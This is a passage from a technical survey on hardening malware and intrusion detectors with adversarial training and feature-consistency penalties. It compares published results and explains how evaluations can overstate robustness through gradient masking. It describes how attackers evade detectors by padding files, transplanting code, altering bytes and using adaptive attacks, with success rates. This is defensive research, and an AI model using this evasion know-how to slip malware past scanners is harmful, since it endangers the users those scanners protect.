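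Using fewer input features can limit how far an attacker can shift the score. In the linear example, the shift was $\varepsilon m n$, so cutting the number of features $n$ from 123 to 30 reduces it by three quarters if the average weight $m$ stays the same. However, networks with the smallest set, 12 features, were easier to fool at some budgets than those with 30, and they also missed more attacks on clean traffic.

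The comparison changes the depth, the features and the training at once, so it doesn't show that adversarial training is useless. Adversarial training might make the small network even more robust. elShehaby and Matrawy also attribute part of the resistance to gradient masking, because hidden units that output zero pass no gradient back to the attack. To that extent, the low success rate reflects a limitation of gradient-based attacks, and a black-box attack might succeed much more often.

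## Adversarial training and consistency penalties in malware classifiers

The developers of ADV_NN and LARAR altered the numbers in flow records without checking that real traffic could produce them. Malware researchers have studied this problem more closely, because a feature vector that evades a detector is useless to an attacker unless a working malicious program can produce it. They call the set of real programs the problem space, to distinguish it from the vectors that a detector computes.

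### From vectors back to programs

Changing the numbers in a digital photograph changes the photograph itself. A malware scanner instead works on features extracted from a file, and the extraction can't be reversed because many files can share one feature vector and many vectors match no file. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from data on botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Three of the features are the total number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. A record with 10 connections of 200 bytes each must have a total of 2,000 bytes. If an attack raises all three numbers by 5%, the recorded total becomes 2,100 bytes, but no traffic can match that record because 10.5 connections of 210 bytes would make 2,205.

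Android detectors often use thousands of yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission or calls a certain function. The usual perturbation budget is then the number of features changed, since changing a feature from 0 to 0.1 means nothing. As with the keywords in a PDF, features are easier to add than to remove. (Monotone detectors exploit this, since adding features can never lower their malware score.)

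Limiting an attack to small changes is less meaningful for malware than for images, because a heavily altered program can still do its damage. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the number of altered bytes only as a rough measure of how hard an attack is.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions for a realisable change. The attacker must be able to make it, the program must keep its malicious behaviour, the result must look plausible to someone who inspects it, and the change must survive any clean-up the scanner does first. An attack hidden in unused bytes at the end of a file fails the last condition if the scanner discards those bytes.

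In networks that read raw bytes, such as MalConv, the first layer replaces each byte value with a learned vector, called an embedding. A gradient step usually lands between the embeddings of real bytes, so the attack has to round to the nearest one. Suppose three byte values have one-dimensional embeddings of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A step from 0.1 to 0.25 rounds back to the original byte, while a step to 0.35 rounds to the second byte.

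Realistic attacks are also slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed 0.002 seconds to alter a vector with PGD and 45.3 seconds to alter a Windows program with AIMED, an attack that edits the file itself. On the same machine, a million examples would take about half an hour with PGD and about 17 months with AIMED. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) cut the time for an Android app from over 200 seconds to about one by working out in advance how each available code change affects the vector. One pass through the training data could still take 15 hours.

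### Whether training on vectors is enough

Doan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, argue that defenders can avoid this expense. Write $\Phi(z)$ for the input vector of a program $z$. Every working altered program $z'$ also has a vector, so the real attacks should be a subset of the possible changes to the vector $x = \Phi(z)$:

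$$\{\Phi(z') : z' \text{ is a working alteration of } z\} \;\subseteq\; \{x+\delta : \delta \text{ is permitted}\}$$

A detector that resists everything on the right must also resist everything on the left, including attacks nobody has invented yet.

The logic is sound, but the set of allowed feature changes has to be large enough to include real attacks. If one byte value makes up 0.4% of a 100,000-byte program, appending another 100,000 bytes of that value raises its share to 50.2%. That is a change of 0.498, so a budget of 0.3 per feature excludes this simple attack.

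The subset argument also holds only if the detector resists the whole set of perturbations, and the one Doan and colleagues built doesn't. They adversarially trained a Bayesian neural network, which averages the predictions of several different networks, on 20 million Windows files. Its accuracy on malware was 95.5% without an attack and 90.5% under PGD with a budget of 0.05, but it fell to 62.9% at 0.1 and 23.1% at 0.3. The argument therefore can't guarantee protection against real alterations that need the larger budgets.

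Their tests on real files went much better. They padded 7,137 malicious programs with 100,000 identical bytes each. An ordinary network caught 69.5% of them, an adversarially trained one 92.6%, and the Bayesian version 99.9%. On 1,001 files from an earlier, stronger attack, the figures were 74.9%, 91.8% and 99.9%. These results show that training on vectors can help against real files. They are weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because neither set was built to evade the hardened networks. Both sets also contain only malware, so these tests give no false-positive rate.

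Dyrmishi and colleagues tested in three fields whether training classifiers on unrealistic adversarial examples, which take little compute to generate, protects them against realistic attacks. It did for botnet traffic. On the Neris dataset, an undefended detector caught none of the realistically altered botnet records, while one trained with ordinary PGD caught all of them. PGD training lowered AUC on clean traffic only slightly, from 97.5% to 97.3%.

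The perfect score is less impressive on Rbot, another of their datasets, where the AUC was only 63.5%. A detector that poor could catch every altered record by also flagging most normal traffic.

Training on unrealistic examples helped only partly with text. Training a film-review classifier on misspelled words raised its accuracy under a synonym-swapping attack from 12.2% to 19.6%, while training it on another synonym attack raised accuracy to 27.5%. With malware, unrealistic examples gave little or no protection, however many Dyrmishi and colleagues used.

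They explain the difference by the direction and size of the changes. For each original input, they measured the cosine between the realistic and unrealistic changes, and divided the length of each change by the distance to the nearest correctly classified example of the attacker's target class. In the botnet data, the two attacks moved records in nearly the same direction, with average cosines between 0.88 and 0.97, and both relied mostly on the number of bytes sent from one port. In the malware data, the directions differed, and PGD's changes were much smaller than the realistic ones.

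This is compatible with the subset relation. PGD training protects a detector mainly around the points that PGD visits, and a real edit may move a program far in a direction PGD never takes. A larger budget might cover that edit, but it would also cover many vectors that no program has, which could lower clean accuracy for no benefit.

Training on realistic adversarial examples may not protect a detector against other realistic attacks. Bostani and colleagues trained Android detectors against PK-Greedy, which has access to the detector's weights, and EvadeDroid, which doesn't. Both produce realisable changes. On DREBIN, a large, sparse feature set, training a neural network on PK-Greedy's examples raised its robust accuracy by 63.6 points against PK-Greedy but by only 0.3 points against EvadeDroid. Training on examples from JSMA, an unrealistic gradient attack, raised it by 59.3 points against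 PK-Greedy and 48.4 points against EvadeDroid. Protection carried over best when the training examples altered the same features that the later attack relied on, whether or not those examples were realistic.

### A consistency penalty for tracing malware to its makers

*RoMA* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of a consistency penalty applied to malware. Its classifier identifies which of 18 hacking groups made a malicious file, rather than separating malware from benign files. Attackers have a reason to interfere with this too, since some groups try to pass as others. The network is a version of MalConv, and the dataset contains 6,360 Windows programs, a fifth of them reserved for testing.

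RoMA alters each training file as follows:

1. It compresses the program with UPX, a packing tool that preserves what the program does but changes its structure.
2. It puts random bytes in four kinds of places where they do no harm: parts of the header, a 1 KB gap before the first section, unused space between sections, and up to 100 KB at the end.
3. A small selector network picks one of 50 stored patterns of change. RoMA adds the pattern to the embeddings in those places and rounds to real bytes.
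4. One gradient step pushes the bytes further towards a wrong attribution, and RoMA rounds again. It also updates the stored pattern, so the next file that uses it starts from a stronger attack.

Because the stored patterns carry progress from one file to the next, a method that takes one gradient step per file can approach the strength of an attack that takes many.

The training loss has an adversarial cross-entropy part and two consistency terms:

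$$\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(p(x),y\big)+0.3\,L_{AC}+0.3\,L_{AD}$$

$L_{AD}$, the distribution loss, is $\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))$, the same output penalty as in TRADES. $L_{AC}$ is a contrastive loss on internal features, which first pass through an extra projection layer used only in training. Writing $u$ for the projected features, it is

$$L_{AC}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{2N}\frac{-1}{|P_i|}\sum_{s\in P_i}\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot u_s/\tau}}{e^{u_i\cdot u_s/\tau}+\sum_{j\in N_i}e^{u_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}$$

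The sum runs over $N$ clean files and their $N$ altered copies. $P_i$ contains the files from the same hacking group as file $i$, clean and altered, and $N_i$ contains the files from all other groups. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.6. The loss therefore pulls an altered file towards its original and all other files from the same group.

How strongly the loss pulls a file toward its own altered copy, rather than toward other programs in its group, depends on the group's size. The smallest groups have just over 100 files, so a batch of 64 contains about one file from each on average. That file's altered copy is then often the only other file in $P_i$, and the loss acts as a consistency penalty that also pushes other groups away. For large groups, most of the pull is between different programs.

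Sun and colleagues compared RoMA with seven alternatives. MalConv and AvastNet have no defence. FGSM-AT trains on single-step attacks in the same four kinds of places, while PGD-2-AT and PGD-4-AT train on two-step and four-step PGD attacks. FGSM-RS and NuAT are single-step methods from image research. C&W is the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | PGD, 70 steps | C&W | Training time |
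|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | 90.06% | 1.72% | 1.72% | 24.10% | – |
| AvastNet | 89.67% | 1.41% | 1.41% | 23.32% | – |
| FGSM-AT | 87.87% | 10.33% | 9.62% | 84.66% | 45 h |
| PGD-2-AT | 88.65% | 31.85% | 25.59% | 86.70% | 59 h |
| PGD-4-AT | 89.59% | 36.85% | 31.61% | 88.65% | 83 h |
| FGSM-RS | 89.44% | 11.50% | 6.89% | 87.25% | 46 h |
| NuAT | 89.51% | 1.80% | 1.80% | 85.68% | 50 h |
| RoMA | 91.00% | 80.13% | 78.79% | 88.02% | 40 h |

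RoMA's robust accuracy under PGD is more than twice that of the next best method, a gap far too large to be chance. RoMA is also the only hardened classifier that beats the undefended ones on clean files, but that lead is about one point, or a dozen test files, and could be chance.

The C&W results are not very informative because the attack is weak here. Even the undefended networks kept about 24% accuracy under it, compared with less than 2% under PGD. Accuracy was still falling for RoMA and its closest competitors at 70 steps of PGD, so the true robust accuracies are probably lower than those in the table, though nothing in the table indicates that RoMA would lose its lead.

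The ablation shows where the improvement comes from. "Stronger attack" here means the stored patterns.

| Stronger attack | Contrastive loss | Distribution loss | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 87.87% | 10.33% |
| no | yes | yes | 90.68% | 14.16% |
| yes | no | no | 83.57% | 51.10% |
| yes | no | yes | 84.42% | 55.71% |
| yes | yes | no | 89.98% | 79.03% |
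| yes | yes | yes | 91.00% | 80.13% |

Strengthening the training attack alone raises robust accuracy by 41 points and lowers clean accuracy by four, the usual trade-off. Adding both consistency terms then raises clean accuracy by 7.4 points and robust accuracy by 29. Nearly all of this gain comes from the contrastive loss. Adding the distribution loss to it raises each accuracy by only about a point, which is within the sampling error of a test set this size.

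Without the stronger attack, though, the two terms add less than four points of robustness. They can only train the network to ignore changes that appear in training, and a single ordinary gradient step doesn't produce the changes that PGD will make later.

These gains are much larger than those from feature penalties in image classifiers or intrusion detectors, and they were achieved without the fixes that Waseda and colleagues recommend. As written, neither term has a stop-gradient, so both can pull the features of clean files towards those of altered ones. The labels in the contrastive loss may compensate by keeping the groups apart.

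Pulling together different programs by the same group also makes the result harder to interpret, because it might improve attribution even if nobody attacked the classifier. Sun and colleagues didn't test a version that compares each file only with its own altered copy, so the clean accuracy could come from the grouping and the robustness from the consistency, or the two effects could be inseparable.

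A malware detector would also use the contrastive loss differently. Programs by one hacking group may share code and tools, whereas malicious files in general have much less in common. A developer could perhaps use malware families as the labels in the contrastive loss and keep two classes in the cross-entropy, but RoMA's results don't show whether that would work. The results also don't include a miss rate or a false-positive rate, because the files are already known to be malware and an error sends investigators after the wrong group.

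### The cost of adversarial training alone

The remaining studies use no feature-consistency penalty. They are still relevant to anyone considering one, because a penalty is normally added to adversarial training, and the developer already has to accept the drawbacks of that training.

Bostani and colleagues built a framework called Rubik to find out what the accuracy-robustness trade-off depends on, and used it to train over 1,000 Android malware detectors. The table shows F1 scores on clean apps. RAMDA is a smaller, denser set of input features than DREBIN.

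| Detector | Features | No defence | PGD | JSMA | PK-Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | DREBIN | 88.9 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 89.1 |
| Decision tree | DREBIN | 81.4 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Linear | DREBIN | 86.1 | 72.6 | 82.5 | 85.1 |
| Neural network | RAMDA | 82.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.6 |
| Decision tree | RAMDA | 79.5 | 63.8 | 72.3 | 77.5 |
| Linear | RAMDA | 71.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 70.9 |

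Neural networks lost almost no accuracy, while the linear detector lost up to 19.5 points. The different attack budgets between rows don't explain this pattern, since on RAMDA the linear detector trained against attacks of only 25 feature changes and the neural network against 90. A linear detector has a single flat boundary, so shifting it to catch altered malware in one place moves it elsewhere too, whereas a neural network can bend its boundary where the attacks are. Training on realistic examples from PK-Greedy reduced accuracy only slightly for every detector, presumably because these examples didn't force the boundary into regions that no real malware can reach.

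The ratio of adversarial to clean samples had a similar effect. Bostani and colleagues altered between 10% and 100% of the malware in each pass through the data. Higher ratios made the linear detector considerably more robust but considerably worse on clean apps, while neural networks often became more robust with little loss. They advise starting with a small share and raising it while monitoring both robustness and performance on clean apps.

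In Rubik, Bostani and colleagues conclude that smooth decision boundaries don't guarantee robustness for binary features, which bears on the idea behind consistency penalties. They measured how often a detector's output changes when its input changes at random within the budget. For a decision tree at three neighbouring budgets, the instability score was 0.16, 0.13 and 0.17, and robust accuracy was 58.1%, 18.8% and 49.2%, so robustness was lowest where instability was also lowest.

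This is weak evidence against the penalties, because they compare a file with an attacked copy rather than a random one. The drop to 18.8% may also be specific to one tree, since the comparison uses fixed random seeds instead of repeated runs.

### Attacks that go beyond the training

REPLICANT is an attack that learns, by trial and error, which pieces of code from harmless apps to transplant into Android malware and when to try the result on the detector. McFadden and colleagues also used it to harden seven detectors over 15 rounds of attack and retraining. After that, REPLICANT succeeded against them only 9.9% of the time on average. It succeeded 62.4% of the time against detectors hardened with APG, an older attack that optimises each app separately.

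The average F1 score in the first month after training fell from 80.4 to 74.8. Three detectors account for nearly all of the drop. A linear detector lost 8 points, a more robust linear design lost 18, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning lost 11. The other four detectors, a random forest and three neural networks, lost less than a point on average. The linear detectors' losses are consistent with Rubik, but the reinforcement-learning result shows that a neural network can also lose F1 substantially.

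Adversarial training helped slightly over three years. Malware and ordinary apps both change with time, so every detector that isn't updated gets worse. A summary score for F1 over the whole period was 26.7 for the original detectors and 29.5 for the adversarially trained ones, with gains in four of the seven. McFadden and colleagues suggest that the altered apps acted as extra malware variants. Updating the detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps helped much more, raising the score to 49.8.

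However, such updates can undo the hardening. When the monthly updates used only clean apps, the success rate of a white-box REPLICANT attack against hardened detectors rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. Including altered apps in each update kept the success rate at 0.6% and the F1 summary at 49.0. The attacker in this test kept using what it had learned at the start, so a real attacker who adapts would probably succeed more often.

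Protection weakened much faster when the attacker got new code. McFadden and colleagues hardened the detectors using half of the available code pieces, then gradually gave the attacker the rest, and REPLICANT's success rate rose from 8.7% to 91.3%. A consistency penalty would have the same weakness, because it compares files only with altered copies that the developer knows how to make.

Nasr and colleagues found an equally severe weakness in Magika, a neural network that Gmail uses to identify file types. Magika sends each attachment to a suitable scanner rather than detecting malware itself, so an attacker who disguises a PDF as another file type may avoid the PDF scanner. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika 90% of the time.

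They then trained a private copy on both clean and altered files. Clean accuracy was 99% without adversarial training, 97% when the training attack could change 10 bytes, and below 90% when it could change 15. The drop from 99% to 97% triples the number of misidentified files, which matters in a service that handles billions of emails. The training added robustness only up to the number of bytes the training attack could change. Attackers who changed more bytes than that succeeded almost every time.

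This version of adversarial training was somewhat unusual because it computed the altered files against the public model rather than the private model being trained. A standard version might do better. Gmail adopted a different defence. A well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed against it 20% of the time.

### Detectors that adapt to new malware

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) reports the largest drop in clean performance. Their detector, AdvDA, turns each Windows program into an image and classifies it with a neural network. Each month it trains on a fixed set of older files and 500 recent ones. An extra loss term makes the internal features of old and new files hard to tell apart.

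That term resembles a consistency penalty, but it aligns two collections of different files rather than a file with its altered copy. It is closer to the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier, so the results below are not a test of feature-consistency penalties.

Li, Akil and Bertino hardened AdvDA against two attacks. PGD perturbs the image, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. MalGuise edits the program itself by rerouting function calls through added code, and needs only the detector's score. The table gives averages over five months and over false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

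| Training attack | Malware caught, clean | PGD success | MalGuise success | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% | 0.2 h |
| PGD, old and new files | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% | 0.9 h |
| MalGuise, new files only | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% | 0.8 h |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% | 18.4 h |

In the last row, the share of clean malware caught fell by 32 to 44 percentage points, depending on the false-positive rate, while robustness was two points higher than in the row above. Training on altered copies of the new files alone barely reduced detection of clean malware.

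Part of the damage may come from how the training set was built. Altered programs replaced the originals, so in the last row the detector trained on no unaltered malware. If the set included only the programs that had evaded the original detector, it also contained much less malware than before. Training with a feature-consistency penalty usually keeps the unaltered files too, which should avoid the worst of these problems.

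Robustness didn't transfer between the attacks. PGD evaded detectors hardened against MalGuise every time, and hardening against PGD didn't reliably lower MalGuise's success rate. The 10.2% in the table is within the month-to-month variation of the undefended detector's 12.9%. PGD changes every pixel slightly, while MalGuise changes a few places a lot, so a network can learn to ignore one kind of change and remain sensitive to the other. The success rates also make all the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because they count only malware that every version had caught before the attack, which leaves out the harder files.

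An obvious response is to train on several attacks at once. *PAD* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023) does this with a mixture of gradient attacks and adds a second network that flags unusual inputs. If the second network flags a file that the first classifies as benign, the system returns "not sure" and leaves the file for further analysis. Unlike LARAR's proposed alarm, this check needs only the file itself, not the clean original for comparison.

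On one of two Android datasets, PAD kept its accuracy above 83.45% under 27 attacks and lost less than 2.16 points on clean apps. The exception was a mimicry attack, which copies the features of several harmless apps in turn and keeps whichever version evades detection. This attack could push accuracy below the levels PAD otherwise maintained when it had 10 harmless apps to imitate on that dataset, or 30 on the other. The attacker doesn't need gradients or knowledge of the network's weights.

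## Testing whether the robustness is real

Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, so it can rise because the detector has become harder to evade or because the attack has become worse at finding evasions that still exist. A feature-consistency penalty can have either effect, and a developer who tests only with the attack used in training may not notice the difference.

### How a penalty can mislead an attack

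Gradient masking is the usual cause of false robustness. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) distinguishes networks that learn to mask their gradients from defences whose design guarantees masking, for instance by adding randomness. A consistency penalty changes only the training, so any masking it causes is learned and can't be found by inspecting the detector's design.

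One form of masking needs only large logits. For a malicious file with logit $s$ and malware probability $p$, the gradient that PGD follows is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,\nabla_x s$$

PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a small factor $1-p$ does not affect the attack until the computer rounds it to zero. In the earlier FGSM example, an attack lowered a logit from 2 to −0.57. If training multiplies the final weights by ten, the same change to the file lowers the logit from 20 to −5.7, and the file still evades detection. But at a logit of 20, $1-p$ is about two billionths, and a program that stores $p$ as a 32-bit number rounds it to exactly 1. The gradient is then zero, so PGD leaves the file unchanged and the failed attack is counted as a successful defence.

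Neither of the common feature-consistency penalties prevents a network's outputs from saturating. Cosine distance ignores the length of the feature vectors, and a network can offset a squared-distance penalty by shrinking its features and enlarging the weights after them. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found this saturation in two-class networks trained on voting data. The networks' outputs were often exactly 0 and 1, and some of the attack's gradients were zero.

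A penalty can also flatten the features near each training file while they still change sharply further away. PGD then starts in a flat region with no useful direction to follow. The network may instead learn to match features only at the few points the training attack visits, so an attack with a different step size or starting point could succeed.

### Results that should cause suspicion

Most of the checks in this table come from the checklist of common testing faults in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019).

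| Check | Suspicious result |
|---|---|
| Compare FGSM with PGD | FGSM evades the detector more often |
| Double the number of PGD steps | Evasions keep increasing |
| Use ten or more random starting points | The extra starts find many new evasions |
| Raise the perturbation budget | Evasions become rarer, or level off well below 100% |
| Run an attack that uses no gradients | It evades more often than white-box PGD |
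| Transfer attacks from a similar network | They evade more often than white-box PGD |
| Try 10,000 random changes per file | They find evasions that PGD missed |
| Attack the same network without the defence | The attack fails there too |

A suspicious result shows that something is wrong with the test but doesn't identify the cause. FGSM did more damage than PGD to several of the intrusion detectors described earlier because PGD's steps were too short to use the whole budget, but masking could produce the same pattern. Plotting the loss around a few inputs helps to tell these causes apart. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) did this for a defence that randomly processes each image and found a spiky loss surface. With the randomness switched off, the surface was much smoother but still had a local minimum that could trap an attack.

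The number of steps matters because a weak attack can seem to have converged when it hasn't. Adversarial logit pairing seemed robust until other researchers ran PGD for 1,000 steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, gradient-free attacks may need over 100,000 queries, so a failed attack with a few hundred is weak evidence of robustness. Some gradient-free attacks also rely on changes in the detector's scores, which saturation can hide. An attack that uses only the final label avoids that problem but needs more queries.

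In the budget check, an attacker who can change every input feature without limit should eventually evade the classifier every time, since they can copy a benign file's features. But if the test protects some features because real attackers can't change them, the success rate may legitimately stay below 100%. A developer can remove that restriction once to check that the attack works.

The evaluation should also combine the attacks, counting a malicious file as missed if any of them gets it past the classifier. Suppose PGD succeeds with 20 of 100 malicious files and a gradient-free attack succeeds with 15, with 10 files in common. An attacker who can try both succeeds with 25 files, so the miss rate is 25%, compared with 20% for PGD alone.

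### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, packaged several of these checks as AutoAttack, the battery behind many of the image results above. Its settings are fixed, so a developer can't weaken it by choosing a bad step size. It counts an input as robust only if all four attacks fail:

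- AutoPGD on the cross-entropy starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- AutoPGD on a second loss aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB (fast adaptive boundary) searches for the smallest change that alters the verdict.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The second loss, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is there to deal with saturation. In its basic form it is

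$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{s_y-\max_{k\ne y}s_k}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}}$$

where $s_y$ is the correct class's logit and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by ten changes neither the ratio nor the verdict.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13. Four of the 49 networks came from defences that shape internal features during training. Feature scattering, for instance, creates training images by pushing their features away from those of the originals. The table gives the four networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10.

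| Defence | Originally reported | AutoPGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric learning | 50.0% | 49.7% | 57.0% | 47.4% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| Class-centre loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Prototype conformity | 32.3% | 8.2% | 33.9% | 0.3% |

The class-centre network is a clear case of masking, because a gradient-free attack did far more damage than a gradient-based one. Feature scattering shows a milder sign of it. AutoPGD lowered its accuracy to 49.0% with the DLR loss in place of cross-entropy, and to 37.3% when it targeted each wrong class in turn. Prototype conformity would have passed the gradient-free check, but its original figure was too high because a better gradient attack could break it. Only the metric-learning network lost little under the full set of attacks, so shaping the features doesn't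 always create false robustness.

AutoAttack doesn't work on a two-class detector without changes, because its DLR loss needs a third logit for the denominator. Using the gap between the only two logits instead would make the ratio always 1 or −1, with no gradient to follow. The simplest alternative is to lower the malware logit $s$ directly, since its gradient doesn't contain the factor $1-p$. *Busting the Paper Ballot* solved the problem with a modified DLR.

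The battery is still in use, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), Yao, Bielik and colleagues searched automatically through combinations of attack components and outperformed the battery on a set of 24 defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They found that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen and concluded that a person has to tailor the attack to each defence. The later automated search casts some doubt on that conclusion, but both results are reasons not to stop at a fixed battery.

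### Attacking the penalised features

The layer that a consistency penalty protects is the obvious target for an adaptive attack. In *LAFEAT*, Yu, Gao and Xu trained a small classifier on a hidden layer of a defended network and ran PGD against that classifier's loss. The resulting images often fooled the whole network. Several defences that had resisted ordinary PGD failed this test, including feature scattering and prototype conformity. Yu and colleagues point out that a loss surface can be flat even when the underlying features are not.

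For a malware detector, an attacker could lower the score and pull the features towards those of a benign file $x_b$ at the same time, by minimising

$$s(x+\delta) + c\,\|h(x+\delta)-h(x_b)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the penalised layer and $c$ sets the weight of the second term. Aiming at benign features is important because, as Park and colleagues' results suggested, an attack on the training penalty alone can be weaker than ordinary PGD. The developer should try several benign files, layers and values of $c$, including zero. If a positive $c$ finds many evasions that $c=0$ misses, the output gradient was misleading.

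### How an adaptive attack broke Android defences

PAD, the Android defence that uses a second network to flag unusual apps, kept its accuracy above 83.45% in earlier tests, even when gradient attacks could change any number of features. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) attacked it with σ-binary, a method built for yes-or-no features.

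During the search, σ-binary lets each feature take values between 0 and 1. It lowers the scores of both networks together with a smooth count of the changed features:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2+\sigma}$$

For a small $\sigma$, each large change adds almost 1 to the sum and each unchanged feature adds 0. The attack then has to round the features back to whole values. Rounding at 0.5 would discard a change of 0.3, even if the evasion depended on it. σ-binary instead sorts the features by the size of their change and switches them one at a time until the app evades detection. Changing only the rounding method raised the Carlini–Wagner attack's success rate against PAD to 36.82%, from 8.25% with the better of two older methods.

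Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran σ-binary for up to 10,000 steps per app. They report using 3,104 malicious test apps, but the stated test share, a fifth of their 11,583 malicious apps, would be only about 2,300. The table shows how often σ-binary succeeded, along with each detector's errors on unaltered apps. rFGSM and MaxMA are two forms of adversarial training, and MaxMA uses a mixture of attacks. For PAD, every app the second network flags counts as malware.

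| Defence | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Clean miss rate | Clean false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 2.13% | 3.13% |
| rFGSM | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 1.13% | 6.45% |
| MaxMA | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 0.77% | 9.61% |
| PAD | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 0.81% | 10.43% |

When the attack targeted only PAD's main classifier, it succeeded just 3.32% of the time. It fooled that classifier every time, but PAD's second network flagged nearly all the altered apps. Targeting both networks raised the attack's success rate to 94.56%. A version of PGD succeeded 79.90% of the time in the same study, so σ-binary's design explains only part of the gap between the earlier and new results.

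Adversarial training still made evasion harder when the attacker could change only a few features. That advantage is hard to measure from the table because the hardened detectors raise two to three times as many false alarms, and some of their extra detections may come from labelling more apps as malware. The attacks also changed feature vectors rather than working apps, so evasion could succeed less often with real malware.

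### Realistic changes and unfamiliar attacks

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, a November 2026 study, tested whether robustness to altered traffic predicts detection of new kinds of attack. It used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a laboratory traffic dataset, and four detectors with no adversarial training. It set each detector's threshold using benign validation flows, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate, and averaged the results over five random seeds.

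The attacker could change 42 of the 82 input features, mainly those that depend on what the attacker sends and when. The study removed addresses, ports and timestamps before training, and rounded whole-number features after each attack. Even so, 74% to 93% of the altered flows, depending on the attack and budget, broke arithmetic identities, such as the rule that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Every clean test flow obeyed these identities.

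The study then recalculated the dependent features after every attack step and repeated the tests. For budgets up to 0.2, the lowest detection rate rose from 90.9% to 94.3% for a convolutional network and fell from 94.6% to 93.2% for a transformer. It stayed at 99.8% for the two detectors built from decision trees. The broken identities therefore hadn't distorted the main results much, although satisfying them doesn't guarantee that real packets could produce a flow.

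To test unfamiliar attacks, the study left one attack family out of training at a time. The next table shows the average detection rate for the left-out families alongside the lowest rate under any of the original attacks with a budget up to 0.2.

| Detector | Altered known attacks | Families left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 99.7% | 40.2% |
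| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% |

The two tree detectors were equally robust, but one caught almost twice as many unfamiliar attacks. A consistency penalty can't directly close this gap because it compares known attacks with altered copies of themselves. The study didn't test whether adversarial training would help.

The neural detectors' robustness may be somewhat overstated. At a budget of 0.2, a gradient-free attack reduced the convolutional network's detection rate to 90.9%, while white-box PGD with ten steps reduced it only to 97.0%. The gradient-free test used fewer flows and a larger share from rare attack families, which may explain some of the difference. Any remaining difference would be a reason to run PGD with more steps.

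### Why two random forests gave opposite results

When a gradient-free method altered attacks one feature at a time, the random forest in that study still caught 99.8% of them, even at a budget of 0.5. An exact search on a sample of flows proved that, for at least 99.8% of them, no permitted change at a budget of 0.2 could evade the forest.

Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, reported almost the reverse in June. Their random forest's accuracy fell from 99.98% to 26.8% at a budget of 0.01. They attribute this to the sharp thresholds in decision trees, which a tiny change in the input can cross, and recommend neural networks instead.

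Sharp thresholds can't be the whole explanation, since both forests had them. The more important difference seems to be which features the attacker could change. Raj and colleagues trained on 30 features, including the flow's identifier, ports and timestamp, and let the attacker change them all. In a laboratory recording, each attack runs at particular times, so a forest can learn to recognise it by its timestamp. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, a budget of 0.01 would move a flow by 14 minutes, possibly outside the period of the attack. A real attacker can also choose when to attack, but errors caused by this shift would reflect a shortcut in the dataset rather than a weakness of forests in general.

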